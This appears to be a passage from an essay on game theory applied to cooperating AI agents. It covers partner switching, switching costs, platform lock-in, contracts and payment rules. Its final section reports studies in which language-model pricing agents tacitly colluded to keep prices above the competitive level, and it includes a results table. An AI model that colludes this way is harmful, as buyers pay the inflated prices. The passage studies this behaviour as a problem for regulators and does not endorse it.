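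Deployed agents can also change partners much faster than operators change the agents' behaviour. *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* shows that when partners change very much faster than behaviour, partner changes have the same effect as changing the payoffs. If two cooperators stay connected 90 per cent of the time and any other pair 30 per cent, the conventional payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 become T = 1.5, R = 2.7, P = 0.3 and S = 0.

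With fast partner changes, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating with a cooperator earns more than defecting against one. Cooperators do better than defectors once they make up more than 20 per cent of the population. Below that share they do worse, so fast partner changes can protect existing cooperation without getting a population out of universal defection.

On the grid, the first few cooperators have to appear close together by chance. An operator could supply the missing cooperators by changing the prompt of a thousand copies of an agent, and have them all cooperate the next day. The operator can switch them to defection just as quickly, and has a reason to if defecting earns more.

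### Staying because leaving is expensive

Switching costs protect defectors when they stop victims from leaving, but they can also deter defectors from exploiting one partner after another. Under the conventional payoffs, a defector that finds a new cooperator every round earns 5 each time. If setting up each new partnership subtracts 3, the defector nets 2 per round, less than the 3 it would earn in a lasting cooperative pair. A victim that expects ten more rounds can still gain by leaving, because moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation adds 2 per round, or 20 in total, and the switching cost of 3 applies only once. If the switching cost were above 20, the victim would do better to stay and defect.

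In *The Agentic Economy* (2025), Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues expect AI agents to make it easier to switch partners. For example, a person who changes tax adviser has to explain their finances again, and an assistant agent could do this for them. They also expect more one-off transactions and fewer long-term relationships. This could hurt cooperation, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet its partner again loses nothing when the partner leaves.

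Technology companies can also restrict whom an agent may deal with. Rothschild and colleagues call the result "agentic walled gardens". Their example is the business agents Meta launched in March 2025, which only users of Meta's platforms could reach. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes Amazon's and OpenAI's agent marketplaces in similar terms. A closed platform can help cooperation by removing fraudulent agents, but if most of the remaining agents defect, its users cannot look for better partners elsewhere.

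Dey and Viradecha report that the large cloud companies use proprietary identities and separate directories for agents, and that nobody has settled how an agent could prove its reputation on another platform. An honest agent that changes platforms may therefore lose its good record and have to start again as a newcomer.

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that agents could weaken this lock-in because they can use a website as a person would, even if it has no API. But it also warns of new lock-in to the software frameworks used to build agents.

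Some agents can't choose their partners. Tomašev and colleagues describe systems in which a coordinator divides a task among sub-agents, checks their work and combines the results. A sub-agent in such a system can't leave an unhelpful partner unless the coordinator reassigns it. The grid results about movement have little bearing on this case, and the agents may not even face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

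### When the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma

Agents that work for one principal may share a goal, such as maximising their total payoff. With the conventional payoffs, two players earn a total of 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. An agent with this goal therefore does better to cooperate whatever its partner does, and it doesn't need to leave or choose partners to avoid mutual defection.

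Agents that share only part of a goal can still escape the dilemma. If an agent gives its partner's payoff a weight w relative to its own, it gains by cooperating whenever w × b > c. When the benefit b is three times the cost c, any weight above one third is enough. But a principal can recreate the dilemma by rewarding each agent only for its own output, since helping a colleague then lowers the helper's reward and raises the colleague's. Tomašev and colleagues suggest passing credit back to every agent that contributed to a result, which would reduce this problem if the system could measure contributions accurately.

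*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents fail despite sharing a goal, from conflict. For example, two agents may both want to finish a project and still edit the same file in incompatible ways. Better communication or a clearer division of work would help them, but changing partners might only interrupt the project.

Contracts can remove the dilemma between agents with different principals. With the conventional payoffs, a penalty of more than 2 for every defection makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. If a court or platform detects only half of all defections, the penalty has to be more than 4.

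Payment rules can do the same. If a buyer owes 10 for finished work and nobody can make it pay, it gains 10 by refusing. In the market that Liu and colleagues built, the contractor was guaranteed half the agreed price, so the buyer could gain only 5. If a platform holds the full price and releases it on delivery, the buyer gains nothing by refusing to pay. Someone still has to judge whether the work is good enough, and a contractor can cut corners that the buyer doesn't notice. Partner choice remains useful for the parts of a deal that a contract can't enforce.

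### When cooperation is collusion

For competing sellers, cooperation can mean keeping prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models two sellers that can each charge a high or a competitive price. Their payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma: a seller earns most by undercutting a rival that keeps its price high, less if both prices are high, less again if both are competitive, and least if its rival undercuts it. If the sellers escape mutual defection, they stop competing on price and buyers pay more.

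Keppo and colleagues then had language model agents, mostly running on DeepSeek-R1, set prices repeatedly. Each agent saw its own sales and profits but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers prompted patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to consider only immediate profit.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
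| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between agents made high prices harder to sustain, except when a larger version of the model faced a smaller one. In that case, the larger led, the smaller followed, and prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level. The number of sellers also affected prices, but three sellers charged more than two, so adding one competitor does not always lower prices.

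Whether agents collude depends partly on how they are deployed. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical products, where buyers take the cheapest offer and competition should push prices close to cost. Agents that set one price per period after seeing every seller's full price history could keep prices high. Other agents received summaries and, every 25 periods, chose probabilities for a range of prices. When these agents competed with one another, prices moved towards cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators need to examine how a company deploys its pricing agent as well as the model and the prompt.

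Buyers' freedom to change partners can break up this kind of cooperation. Suppose two sellers each sell one item to each of 50 customers, at a price of 15 and a cost of 10 per item, so each earns 250. If one lowers its price to 14 and all of its rival's customers switch, it earns 400. If lock-in lets only ten of them switch, it sells 60 items and earns 240, less than the 250 it would earn by keeping its price at 15. Easier switching gives a seller more reason both to treat its customers well and to defect against its rivals by undercutting them.

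A regulator that wants to encourage cooperation between AI agents therefore has to consider who else the cooperation affects. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem in governing groups of agents. The sellers' payoffs alone can't distinguish the two. In the example above, keeping the price at 15 instead of 10 earns the two sellers an extra 500 between them, and their 100 customers pay all of it.
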